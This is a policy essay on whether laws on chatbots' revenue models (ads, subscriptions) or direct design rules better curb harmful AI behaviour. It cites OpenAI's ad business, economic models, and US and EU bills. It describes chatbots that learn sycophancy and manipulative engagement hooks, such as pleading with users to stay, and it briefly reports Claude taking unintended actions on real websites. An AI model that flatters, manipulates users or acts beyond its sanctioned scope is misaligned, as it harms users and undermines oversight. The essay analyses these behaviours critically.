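# Regulating how AI products earn money as a way to change how they behave

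## How AI products earn money and how income can shape their behaviour

Companies that run AI chatbots pay for computing every time somebody asks a question, and they recover the money from subscribers, business customers or advertisers. Some policymakers believe that a chatbot's revenue model, the way it earns money, affects its behaviour, such as how readily it flatters people or how long it draws out a conversation. They propose to change that behaviour by restricting how companies earn money. For example, they could ban advertising based on personal profiles or require companies to offer an alternative to it. Others would regulate the systems directly, through rules on design, testing and output. Still others would leave advertising alone, mainly because it pays for chatbot access for people who would otherwise go without.

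The dispute gained weight in 2026, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began to sell advertising inside its chatbot.

### What the companies sell

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI counts, 100 million, or one in twelve, subscribe, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Subscribers pay a monthly fee for better models and higher limits, but their use is still capped. In November OpenAI corrected a billing error in its GPT-6.2 models and warned subscribers that one of the models would now use up their allowance 40% faster. Heavy users will have to buy extra capacity more often or move to a more expensive plan, as the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA noted in *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026). A heavy user who costs the company money on a flat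 fee can therefore become a source of income by buying extra capacity.

Business customers buy accounts for their employees, or connect their own software to a model and pay by volume. OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*) that its annualized business revenue had doubled in the third quarter. Anthropic relies more heavily on business customers than OpenAI does and has publicly ruled out advertising in its chatbot, Claude. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter, so a large AI company can evidently grow without advertising.

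Companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant, often add small in-app purchases, such as extra messages or clothes for the on-screen character.

Most of the proposed restrictions address income from advertising, and ChatGPT is not the only AI product that carries ads. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) describes how Google, Microsoft and Meta also use AI products for advertising. Google uses both a person's query and the text of the generated answer to serve ads in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. Microsoft uses signals from the conversation to pick ads in its assistant, Copilot. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses what people do with its AI features to personalise advertising across its apps. An assistant can therefore bring its owner advertising income without showing any ads itself.

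### The growth of advertising in ChatGPT

According to Simon's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*, OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT, and the tests had begun by early February. Simon attributes the move to very high costs, impatient investors and the many users who will probably never pay. Ji and colleagues report that, at launch, users could avoid the ads by upgrading to the Plus or Pro plan, or by accepting fewer messages a day on the free plan. OpenAI also promised that it would always offer a plan without ads, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an early account of the tests, noted that the company had left open the possibility of extending ads to other paid plans.

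ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. By late March the American pilot had passed $100 million in annualised revenue, with more than 600 advertisers (Babu, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*, 2026). The ads reached Europe on 24 August (Euronews, *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week*, 2026). They run in 31 European countries, and only users of the free plan and of Go, a cheap paid plan, see them (Constantin, *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*, 2026). On 31 August OpenAI put its annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion, less than 200 days after the launch (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By October the company had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

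The newest figure for ChatGPT's advertising income is an annualised $3 billion, which Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave at an industry event in early December. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) adds that the pace before the holiday season was $2 billion. An annualised figure, or run rate, scales the income of a recent period up to twelve months, and that period can be as short as a day. Friar herself warned, InternetUA reports, that the $3 billion extrapolates from the peak of Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

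A generous upper estimate of OpenAI's ad revenue in 2026 is about $1.2 billion. This assumes that the run rate jumped to each reported level as soon as the previous report was out, and that every day in December was as good as Cyber Monday. OpenAI had said in April that it expected $2.5 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI notches 1 billion ad milestone*. The company's revenue from all sources was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, and advertising at its pre-holiday pace supplied about 4% of that. Advertising income therefore offers little leverage over OpenAI's behaviour, although that income grew about twentyfold between March and November.

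OpenAI says that in most ChatGPT ad campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or bid for an outcome, such as a purchase. Under these terms, an hour of idle chat earns OpenAI ad money only if it leads to more clicks or purchases. This pricing most directly rewards conversation about things people might buy, so the common complaint that advertising rewards time spent is somewhat too simple for ChatGPT.

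OpenAI says that it labels the ads in ChatGPT, keeps them separate from the answers and does not let them influence those answers. Experiments on other chatbots can test how much advertising changes answers when a company does not separate the two. Even if OpenAI fully keeps its word, income could still influence ChatGPT's answers indirectly.

### From income to answers

Revenue can influence which metrics a company uses, and those metrics can influence how it tests its product. The tests can then affect the signals used in training, and so how the system responds. The company makes a decision at each step.

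The link from revenue to metrics is unusually well documented at OpenAI. On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's most important metric would now be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users. This is expected future income, reduced to account for the wait. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 due in twelve months counts as $100 today. Brockman wrote that weekly users are a proxy that would "require a second step to turn into revenue". He asked employees to weigh the effect on revenue before pursuing a project, and to plan over about six months instead of two years. Constantin connects the change with OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public in 2027.

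The memo is good evidence that income shapes a company's metrics, and equally good evidence that the company still has a choice of metric. OpenAI had ranked users first until that week, and in August it had called protecting people's trust the "North Star" of its advertising business. 凤凰网科技 reports that Brockman himself told staff to resist commercial pressures that get in the way of the company's mission. OpenAI also doesn't need the money immediately. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, but a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it holds $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate.

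Revenue over several years is a poor guide to small design changes, such as the colour of a button, so product teams judge them by measures that move within days, such as messages sent, return visits or renewals. They show the new version to a random group of users and the old version to another group, and keep whichever scores better. The measure that a company or a training process tries to raise is its optimisation target. When the target is how much and how often people use the product, it is usually called engagement. A company could instead ask users whether they had finished what they came to do, run the test for three months rather than a week, or refuse to ship any change that raises complaints.

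A target can shape the model itself through training. Developers score a chatbot's answers and adjust the model so that it produces more of what scores well. The scores may come from hired raters, other AI models or users who click a thumbs-up. In spring 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of its GPT-4o model, among other changes. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them at the expense of accuracy. The episode supports the claim that training on user approval can change behaviour, but it is not evidence that advertising was the cause, since OpenAI was not selling ads in ChatGPT at the time.

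Companies have the most freedom at this point on the route from income to behaviour, because selling ads or subscriptions doesn't oblige them to train on clicks, replies or return visits. A company can keep such data out of training, or correct the product afterwards with written instructions to the model or with filters. OpenAI does something similar for ad placement. Constantin describes an automated check that assesses whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable or sensitive before an ad appears. OpenAI presumably gives up some income this way. Outsiders can read about such measures when a company announces them, but they can rarely see which metrics decided a product test or went into a training score, so the middle of the route is the hardest part to establish.

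Income can also affect answers without passing through tests or training, simply by determining how much computing a company spends on each user. Ji and colleagues model this mathematically. In their model a single company sells several plans and chooses, for each, the quality of the answers, the amount of advertising and the price. Users differ in how much they value quality, a number θ between 0 and 1 that the company cannot observe. If the company improves its cheap plan, some people who would have paid for the expensive one switch down. The worth of a user of type θ, after subtracting that loss, is

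v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

where F(θ) is the share of users with a value below θ and f is the corresponding density. If users are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this comes to 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below one half. A company that lives on subscriptions alone would offer that half of the public nothing useful, although they would value the service. Advertising income can make them worth serving.

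Some customers lose out in the same model. Mid-tier plans, which carry some ads, are worse than they would be if the company sold only subscriptions. Because these plans are now a weaker alternative, the company can charge premium customers more for the same ad-free service. It is uncertain how much of this applies to the real market, because Ji and colleagues assume a monopoly, whereas OpenAI competes with Google and Anthropic. They also assume that better answers make ads more valuable. Still, the model illustrates how a rule about ads can affect people who never see one.

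### A follow-up question at the end of every answer

In a hypothetical example, a product team proposes that its chatbot end every answer with a question, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a weekly plan?" In a two-week test, the group that gets the questions sends 10% more messages.

Whether a company benefits when its AI asks questions that prolong a conversation depends on its revenue model. If ads appear beside the conversation, more messages create more places for ads, and the user's replies may reveal what to advertise. If the company uses conversations to target ads elsewhere, the replies are still useful. A companion app that sells extra messages earns more once the user runs out of free ones. When a subscriber pays a flat fee, extra messages only add computing costs, unless they make the subscriber more likely to renew. A business customer that pays by volume gets a larger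 bill and may well ask for the questions to stop.

Suppose a team aims to increase the number of messages users send, and ships a feature that makes the model ask them questions. Later, the developers also start rewarding the model in training when the user replies. The model then learns to ask questions that people find hard to ignore, such as "Do you want to know the one mistake that ruins most of these plans?" This habit is harder to remove than a setting. If a legislature bans the company's ads the next year, the model will keep asking such questions until somebody retrains it or instructs it otherwise.

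The company could have stopped this at several points. It could have counted finished tasks, so that a question that only prolonged the chat would have scored badly. It could have kept replies out of the training scores. It could also have told the model to ask only when it lacks information it needs. Because some follow-up questions are useful, a rule against the other kind will be awkward to write.

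### Rules on revenue and rules on systems

A revenue rule is a law that restricts or prescribes how a product may earn money. For example, Article 28(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online intermediaries, forbids online platforms to show minors advertising based on profiling. A technical rule is a law on how a company designs, trains or tests a system, or on how the system may respond, whatever the product's revenue model. For example, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. This applies equally to chatbots funded by subscriptions and those funded by ads.

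Rules on advertising revenue differ greatly in how much they restrict. In EU data protection law, profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer things such as a person's interests, situation or behaviour. Profiled advertising, which its critics call surveillance advertising, relies on such inferences, while contextual advertising relies only on the page or conversation in view. A company could still sell contextual ads under a ban on profiling, but not under a ban on all advertising. The Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in the United States in 2026, would ban all chatbot advertising to minors, according to Ji and colleagues.

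OpenAI selects ads in ChatGPT from the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, from the person's wider use of ChatGPT as well. The distinction between these two methods is less reassuring in a chatbot than on a newspaper's website. Someone who reads an article about mortgages reveals an interest in mortgages, while someone who asks a chatbot about them may also reveal a salary, a divorce and a deadline. An advertising system could use these details without a stored profile.

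Suppose that each extra exchange prompted by a follow-up question costs 0.4 cents in computing and brings in 1 cent with profiled ads or 0.6 cents with contextual ones. A ban on profiling cuts the gain from 0.6 cents to 0.2, so the feature remains profitable. A ban on all advertising turns the gain into a loss of 0.4 cents, and the company would drop the feature unless it helped to sell something else. If computing cost 0.7 cents instead, the ban on profiling would be enough to make the feature lose money. Legislators can also cap the amount of advertising, and in some versions of Ji and colleagues' model, consumers as a group do better under a moderate cap than under either a complete ban or no limit.

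Whether a government should try to change chatbots through their income depends on three questions. The first is whether revenue determines what companies optimise for. If subscription companies end up training for the same things as companies that sell ads, changing the revenue model will achieve little. The second is whether revenue rules would constrain companies. A company that loses one source of income may find another that rewards the same behaviour, or it may fall outside the wording of the law. For instance, the European Commission designated ChatGPT in August as a very large online search engine, while Article 28(2) refers to online platforms. The third is whether technical rules would work better. They address the behaviour itself, but a regulator who wants to forbid manipulative follow-up questions has to define them first and then find them among the conversations of more than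 a billion people.

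## The case for restricting how AI products earn money

Supporters of revenue rules argue that private conversations are hard to police. If a harmful behavior persists because it earns money, a legislature can remove the earnings and leave the company to find the behavior and train it out of the product. Campaigners and legal scholars first developed this argument for social media.

### The argument against social media's revenue model

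In March 2020 Ranking Digital Rights, an American research programme that scores technology companies on human rights, published *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model*, by Nathalie Maréchal and Ellery Roberts Biddle. The report called for a strong federal privacy law and more transparency about the algorithms, rather than new rules on speech. Politicians were then arguing about which posts Facebook and YouTube should remove, and whether to make the companies liable for the rest. Maréchal and Biddle thought they were focusing on the wrong problem, because a false post does little damage until an algorithm recommends it to a million people or an advertiser pays to show it to those most likely to believe it. Both systems run on personal data, and targeted advertising funds both.

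Lina Khan and David Pozen had reached a similar conclusion from company law in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They were responding to Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor who wanted online platforms to owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, much like those doctors owe patients. Khan and Pozen objected that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. Facebook's income depended on keeping people on the site and gathering data about them, so the two loyalties would conflict every day. A duty strict enough to protect users would forbid much of what Facebook did to make money, while a looser one would change little and make the company look more trustworthy than it was. They urged lawmakers to consider changing the revenue model or the structure of the market instead. Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American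 consumer protection and competition agency.

In January 2022, Representatives Anna Eshoo and Jan Schakowsky and Senator Cory Booker introduced a bill based on this argument, the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act. It would have stopped companies from using personal data to target ads, except for a person's rough location, such as their city. It expressly allowed contextual advertising. The bill never left committee.

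### When only part of a job pays

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of jobs that consist of several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher drills the pupils for the test and spends less time encouraging their curiosity, which the test doesn't measure. Even a hardworking, honest teacher can do this, because time spent on one task can't be spent on the other.

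The same reasoning applies to a company that runs a chatbot. Suppose it puts an amount of effort *a* into raising advertising income, which it can count to the cent, and an amount *b* into giving advice that is good for the user, which is hard to measure. In a simplified version of the model, the company chooses *a* and *b* to make the following as large as possible:

pa + qb − ½(a² + b²) − γab

Here p is the advertising income from each unit of effort, and q is what good advice is worth to the company anyway, through its reputation or the consciences of its staff. The remaining terms are costs. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. As long as neither amount is negative, the best choice is

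a = (p − γq) / (1 − γ²) and b = (q − γp) / (1 − γ²)

When q = 1 and γ = 0.5, the company puts all its effort into good advice if p is 0.5 (a = 0, b = 1). If p is 1, it puts two thirds of a unit into each task. If p is 2, it puts two units into advertising income and none into good advice, even though good advice is worth as much to it as before.

Paying companies more for good advice would require measuring how good the advice is, and that measurement is missing. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer can do better with a fixed wage than with a bonus for the measurable task. Supporters of revenue rules similarly want a lower p.

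The argument depends on γ being positive. If better advice brings in more advertising income, γ is negative, and a higher p makes the advice better. Ji and colleagues assume this kind of relationship in their model of chatbot plans. The assumption is plausible for someone choosing a washing machine, because a user who gets good recommendations will come back and buy again. It is much less plausible for someone who can't sleep after a divorce, when the best advice may be to ring a friend. So the multitask model gives stronger support for restricting advertising around personal problems than for a general ban.

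### Goutbeek's case for acting early

*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) also focuses on personal problems. Jitse Goutbeek wrote it in April as a fellow of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. He hoped to influence the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a consumer law that the European Commission proposed that November.

Goutbeek thinks companion chatbots are not inherently good or bad. In clinical trials, therapy chatbots have reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety compared with being on a waiting list, while other chatbots have made users dependent or reinforced their delusions. He attributes much of the difference to design, such as the chatbot's emotional tone and how readily it agrees with users. Since companies choose the design, he asks what they earn from harmful designs.

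Under advertising, he argues, they earn more from users who stay longer, reveal more and are easier to influence. Companion chatbots do hold people's attention. The average user of Character.AI spends 93 minutes a day in conversation. In a trial with 3,532 participants, relationship-oriented AI increased emotional attachment. Participants assigned to more frequent use wanted more of it, but their well-being did not measurably improve. People also tell empathetic chatbots more about themselves, which helps advertisers target them. In experiments, conversations with AI have shifted voters' preferences by two to three points, about four times the effect of traditional advertising.

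These findings are good evidence that chatbots have abilities advertisers would pay for, but they don't compare chatbots that carry ads with chatbots that don't, so they aren't evidence that advertising led any company to develop those abilities. Pricing ChatGPT's ads by clicks and purchases weakens the point about time, but it makes users who are easy to influence more valuable.

Goutbeek adds that social networks could let their quality decline because people who left would lose touch with their friends. Chatbot users can leave more easily, so companies have a reason to make them emotionally attached. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back within days. The companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, then restored it after users reacted as if they had lost a partner. But OpenAI did not yet sell ads in ChatGPT, and Replika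 earned most of its revenue from subscriptions, so companies can evidently profit from attachment without relying on ads. Goutbeek nevertheless considers subscriptions broadly aligned with users' interests, because the company pays for the computing behind every prompt.

Existing law forbids some of the worst behaviour, but Goutbeek doubts that regulators could prove a violation. The AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques, but a chatbot may have learned in training to flatter lonely people without anyone at the company intending it. The harm may also build up over months of conversation that no inspector reads, or appear only in some languages. Advertising is easier to prove, because the advertisement appears on the screen and the advertiser's payment is recorded in a contract and an invoice. This is probably the best practical reason to regulate the income instead of the conversation.

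Finally, Goutbeek argues that companies abandon voluntary promises under financial pressure. Facebook once promised its users strong control over their data, OpenAI moved from a non-profit to a for-profit structure, and Anthropic dropped a safety pledge in February 2026. These examples show that such promises can fail, but not how often. He concludes that legislators should act before investors count on the advertising revenue. ChatGPT's advertising income has grown many times over since he wrote, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, so by his reasoning much of the opportunity has passed.

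### His two proposals

Goutbeek would bar advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes, even if the company designed them for something else. A company that wanted to sell ads would have to show that its product neither responds to therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy. OpenAI already tries to keep ads out of sensitive conversations, but the test applies to the whole product, so ChatGPT would have to give up either advertising or emotional support.

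In practice this comes close to banning ads in general-purpose chatbots. It also brings back some of the difficulty Goutbeek wants to avoid, since someone has to define simulated empathy and test for it. At least the company would carry the burden of proof, and a regulator could withhold permission for ads until the company met it. Goutbeek answers the objection that advertising pays for free access by arguing that therapy tools with real benefits should go through medical approval and reach patients through healthcare.

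If this restriction proves politically impossible, Goutbeek would settle for a ban on paid influence inside answers. A maker of sleeping pills could still buy a labelled box below the reply, but could not pay the company to have the chatbot recommend its pills. Goutbeek expected little resistance because, according to him, no major provider sold paid recommendations in April and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly ruled them out. For the same reason, the ban would at first do little more than hold companies to a promise they have already made. They could also keep collecting intimate data to choose the ads below replies.

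Goutbeek does not expect advertising rules to be enough. He also wants independent safety ratings and a duty of care for companies whose chatbots people trust with their emotional problems. Combining the duty with an advertising ban partly answers Khan and Pozen's objection, because a company that owed its users care could not also sell advertisers access to them.

### Hitzig's resignation and Anthropic's promise

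The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from her research job at OpenAI as the company began to test ads, and explained why in *The New York Times* on 11 February 2026. She said people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and beliefs about God, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. In a passage that Goutbeek quotes, she wrote that advertising built on that archive "creates potential for manipulation that we do not have ...".

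Hitzig accepted that AI is expensive and that advertising can be a legitimate way to pay for it, and she did not call for a ban. Her alternatives included charging businesses more to subsidise free users, and giving an independent body binding power over how conversations are used. The ads were only days old, so her article is better evidence that people inside OpenAI took the danger seriously than that the danger had come about.

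A week earlier, Anthropic had published a statement against advertising titled *Claude is a space to think*. The company promised to keep Claude free of ads, including ads that appear beside an answer and don't influence it. It reasoned that advertising income leads a company to value time spent and return visits, although the most useful conversation may be short. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore the causes, while one with ads would also have a possible sale to consider.

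Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position. It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up relatively little by refusing ads, and it used the refusal in a television campaign aimed at ChatGPT. A law against chatbot advertising would burden OpenAI without affecting Anthropic's income. Anthropic also allows in its statement that it may change its mind, and promises to explain why if it does. Anyone who shares Goutbeek's view of voluntary promises should want a law even if they find Anthropic's reasoning convincing.

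### Bills in the United States

Most of the federal proposals protect only children and teenagers. Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act is the closest to Goutbeek's thinking. It aims to change companies' "core financial incentives" in training chatbots, according to his office's *Youth AI Privacy Act One Pager*. Under the August text of the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a company that knows a user is under 18 may not configure its chatbot to advertise to that user. The chatbot also may not recommend a product if the company's financial connection with the seller materially affects the recommendation. This second prohibition is Goutbeek's fallback, limited to minors. "Knowledge" includes what a company should infer from objective circumstances, so a company could not avoid the prohibitions by not asking for a user's age.

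The bill also contains technical rules, such as bans on push notifications and on rewards for time spent. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote on 5 August with several amendments, as it reported in *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The committee kept the advertising ban but removed individuals' right to sue, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The bill now awaits a vote of the full Senate.

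The committee approved an amended version of the CHATBOT Act on the same day. The version that Senator Ted Cruz and three colleagues introduced in April, the *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would forbid companies to use the personal data of users they know to be under 18 for targeted advertising. But its definition of targeted advertising excludes ads that respond to the user's most recent prompt. If a 15-year-old writes that she hates her body, the company could show her an ad for diet products. The April text also applies only to services that primarily provide a chatbot, so an assistant inside a social network may not be covered.

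The People-First Chatbot Act, which Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced on 9 July, would protect adults as well. According to EPIC (2026), it limits the use of chat logs and personal data for targeted advertising. The federal bill builds on a model text, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), which bars companies from using a person's chat log to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. This would rule out even contextual advertising based on the conversation. The federal bill had not advanced by late August, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026).

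The three texts treat the same ad quite differently:

| How the company places the ad | Youth AI Privacy Act (under 18) | CHATBOT Act as introduced (under 18) | People-First model text (all ages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ad for every user | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chosen from the latest message | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Chosen from earlier conversations | Banned | Banned if they count as personal data | Banned |
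| Paid recommendation inside the answer | Banned if payment materially affects it | Allowed if it responds to the latest message | Banned if the company uses the chat to choose it |

A ban that covers only minors does little to change what companies optimise for. Teenagers and adults often use the same model, so if a company trained that model to raise advertising income from adults, teenagers would still use it, even if they never saw an ad. OpenAI said in January that during its ad tests it would not show ads to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, so for ChatGPT, Markey's ban would mostly make an existing policy mandatory.

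COPPA 2.0, an update of the 1998 law on children's online privacy, covers online services more generally. It would prohibit targeted advertising to children and teenagers, according to Senator Cassidy's office in *Cassidy Legislation to Protect Children and Teens Online Passes Senate* (2026). The Senate passed its version in March, and the House passed another on 29 June, by 267 votes to 117, as part of a larger package. Bernard (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* that the package was unlikely to pass the Senate. The House version leaves stronger state protections in place, as Brookings notes in *Congress should make children's privacy the on-ramp to a national privacy law*. Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers in identical form will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

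State legislators had introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Most of the laws they have enacted regulate chatbots' conversations with users. Of the 16 laws on Gluck and Fryc's list in August, 14 required regular disclosures, such as reminders that the chatbot is not human.

Utah has gone further with HB 452, a law on mental-health chatbots that took effect in 2025. Companies must label any ad in the conversation, and they may not use what a person types to choose or tailor ads for other products. The law is narrower than Goutbeek's proposal because it covers chatbots that people would expect to provide therapy, and probably not a general assistant that someone happens to confide in. A second Utah bill with advertising restrictions, HB 438, failed to become law this year.

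## The case for regulating design and behaviour directly

Most of the chatbot laws that American states have passed regulate chatbots' conversations with users rather than advertising. The reasoning is that legislators who want to stop chatbots from manipulating people can forbid manipulation directly, regardless of who pays for the chatbot.

### Aiming at the harm

Suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it hates being alone at night and begs her to stay. The plea can make money under any revenue model, even subscriptions, because it can make users feel guilty about cancelling. A ban on pleading would cover every app, while a ban on advertising would affect only apps with ads, and those could switch to subscriptions and keep the plea.

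A ban on pleading would also still allow harmless advertising. If someone asks a chatbot which tent to buy and sees a labelled ad for a tent below the answer, it is hard to see who is harmed. A general ban on chatbot ads would remove that ad along with those that exploit people in distress.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) take no side on particular policies in *Mapping AI Policy*, but they argue that a rule is likely to work better the more exactly legislators identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. Ambrose (2026) applies similar thinking to chatbots in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. She recommends transparency, tools for parents and targeted safeguards against documented harms, and she opposes blanket bans and age checks copied from social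 media laws.

The argument is strongest for faults that come from training, such as the sycophancy that models can learn from users' ratings. A charity that gave its chatbot away would have the same problem. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of a Californian bill, quotes Myra Cheng and colleagues, who write in *Science* that users prefer sycophancy and that it drives engagement, so there has been "little incentive for sycophancy to diminish". Commercial motives may therefore explain why companies are slow to remove the fault, but removing ads would not change users' preference for flattery.

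Other faults have no visible connection with income. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Advertising incentives don't explain these actions, and a law about what chatbots tell their users would not have prevented them. Preventing them would take a rule on how developers test and contain their models.

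### The AI Act and the code of practice

The EU has no law specifically about AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) point out in a briefing for the European Parliament, but several general laws may apply to them. The most direct is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans companies from selling or using an AI system that employs "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if those techniques materially distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". A separate ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, and it also requires a distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

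A user who stays up another twenty minutes because a chatbot begged her to has arguably made a decision she would not otherwise have made. But twenty minutes of lost sleep is not significant harm, so a single plea is almost certainly legal. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, accept that harm can accumulate over time. A regulator could bring a case about someone who lost sleep, work and friends over a year, if it could show that the chatbot caused these losses. The Act's list of vulnerabilities includes a child's age but not loneliness.

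According to the recitals, a company need not have intended the harm. This partly answers Goutbeek's worry about chatbots that learn to manipulate without anyone planning it, although the word "purposefully" still leaves room for argument. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticises the Act's "feeble safeguards" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026).

The Act also has duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can meet these duties. For the most capable models, the code lists four risks that a developer must assess and reduce to an acceptable level before release. One is "harmful manipulation", which the code describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs".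 Claude's actions on real websites fit better under another of the four, the loss of human control over a model.

Of the European rules discussed here, only the code applies to the model itself, before anyone has decided how to make money from it. But it covers manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so a chatbot that pressures one user to keep talking at bedtime would not breach it. A model found in testing to be capable of keeping millions of people talking against their wishes would be closer to what the code covers. A small company that builds a companion on somebody else's model normally has no duties under this part of the code, even if it wrote the instruction telling the companion to plead with users to stay.

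### Two European proposals

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026 to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems (*Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that Article 14 would require companies to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The requirement would apply to any AI companion or general chatbot that minors can use.

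The EU KIDS Act would be much stricter on chatbots than Article 5 of the AI Act. A regulator would have to show only that emotional dependency was likely, not that significant harm was likely as well or that the chatbot used manipulative or deceptive techniques. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* reports that platforms would have to demonstrate that their services are safe by design. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

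A chatbot that regularly begs children to stay would probably violate Article 14, but milder cases are harder to judge. Roeingh says a grey area begins when regular use becomes reliance, and one of his examples is a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves. A ten-year-old may take this seriously, while a seventeen-year-old may laugh at it. A company would have to predict which features lead to dependency, although the same warmth that creates dependency may comfort a lonely teenager.

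Roeingh also criticises the proposal because Article 14 does not expressly address training, where much of this behaviour originates. The omission seems less serious than he suggests, because a company responsible for what its chatbot does has to remove the behaviour somehow, and will have to retrain the model if filters and instructions don't work. A law that prescribed a training method could also be out of date before it came into force.

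Article 14 also prohibits chatbots from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, with an exception for safety. The prohibition makes it hard for a companion chatbot to complain that a child didn't talk to it the day before. But if the child mentioned suicide that day, the company needs a record of it, so the exception requires the company to store and check the same conversations that the chatbot is otherwise barred from using.

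The DFA, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, is also not yet law. It would protect adults too, and would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) summarises Article 10 as an outright ban on "deceptive or manipulative interfaces". An annex lists designs that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. The proposal would also regulate addictive design features.

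Two less conspicuous clauses matter more for the pleading chatbot. Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. Article 3(3) of the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is such a decision, so a company could not defend the chatbot's pleading by arguing that the user had bought nothing. Under Article 5(3), a person can be vulnerable because of personal circumstances, which could include a bereavement or a divorce. This covers more than the AI Act's list of vulnerabilities, and EU consumer law doesn't generally require significant harm.

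It is less certain that a chatbot's sentences count as part of an interface. Lawyers developed the idea of a manipulative interface, or dark pattern, for things like a pale grey cancel button on a white background. A chatbot writes new pleas each time, and its designers may never have seen them. Sibony and colleagues consider it an open question whether the proposal will protect consumers well from AI agents.

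### California's second attempt

California tried to forbid chatbots to prolong conversations, gave up the idea, and returned to it a year later for children only.

An early version of California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, covered users of all ages. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee. That would have restricted a chatbot's plea at bedtime to keep talking, but also many useful follow-up questions and perhaps a reminder to practise Spanish tomorrow.

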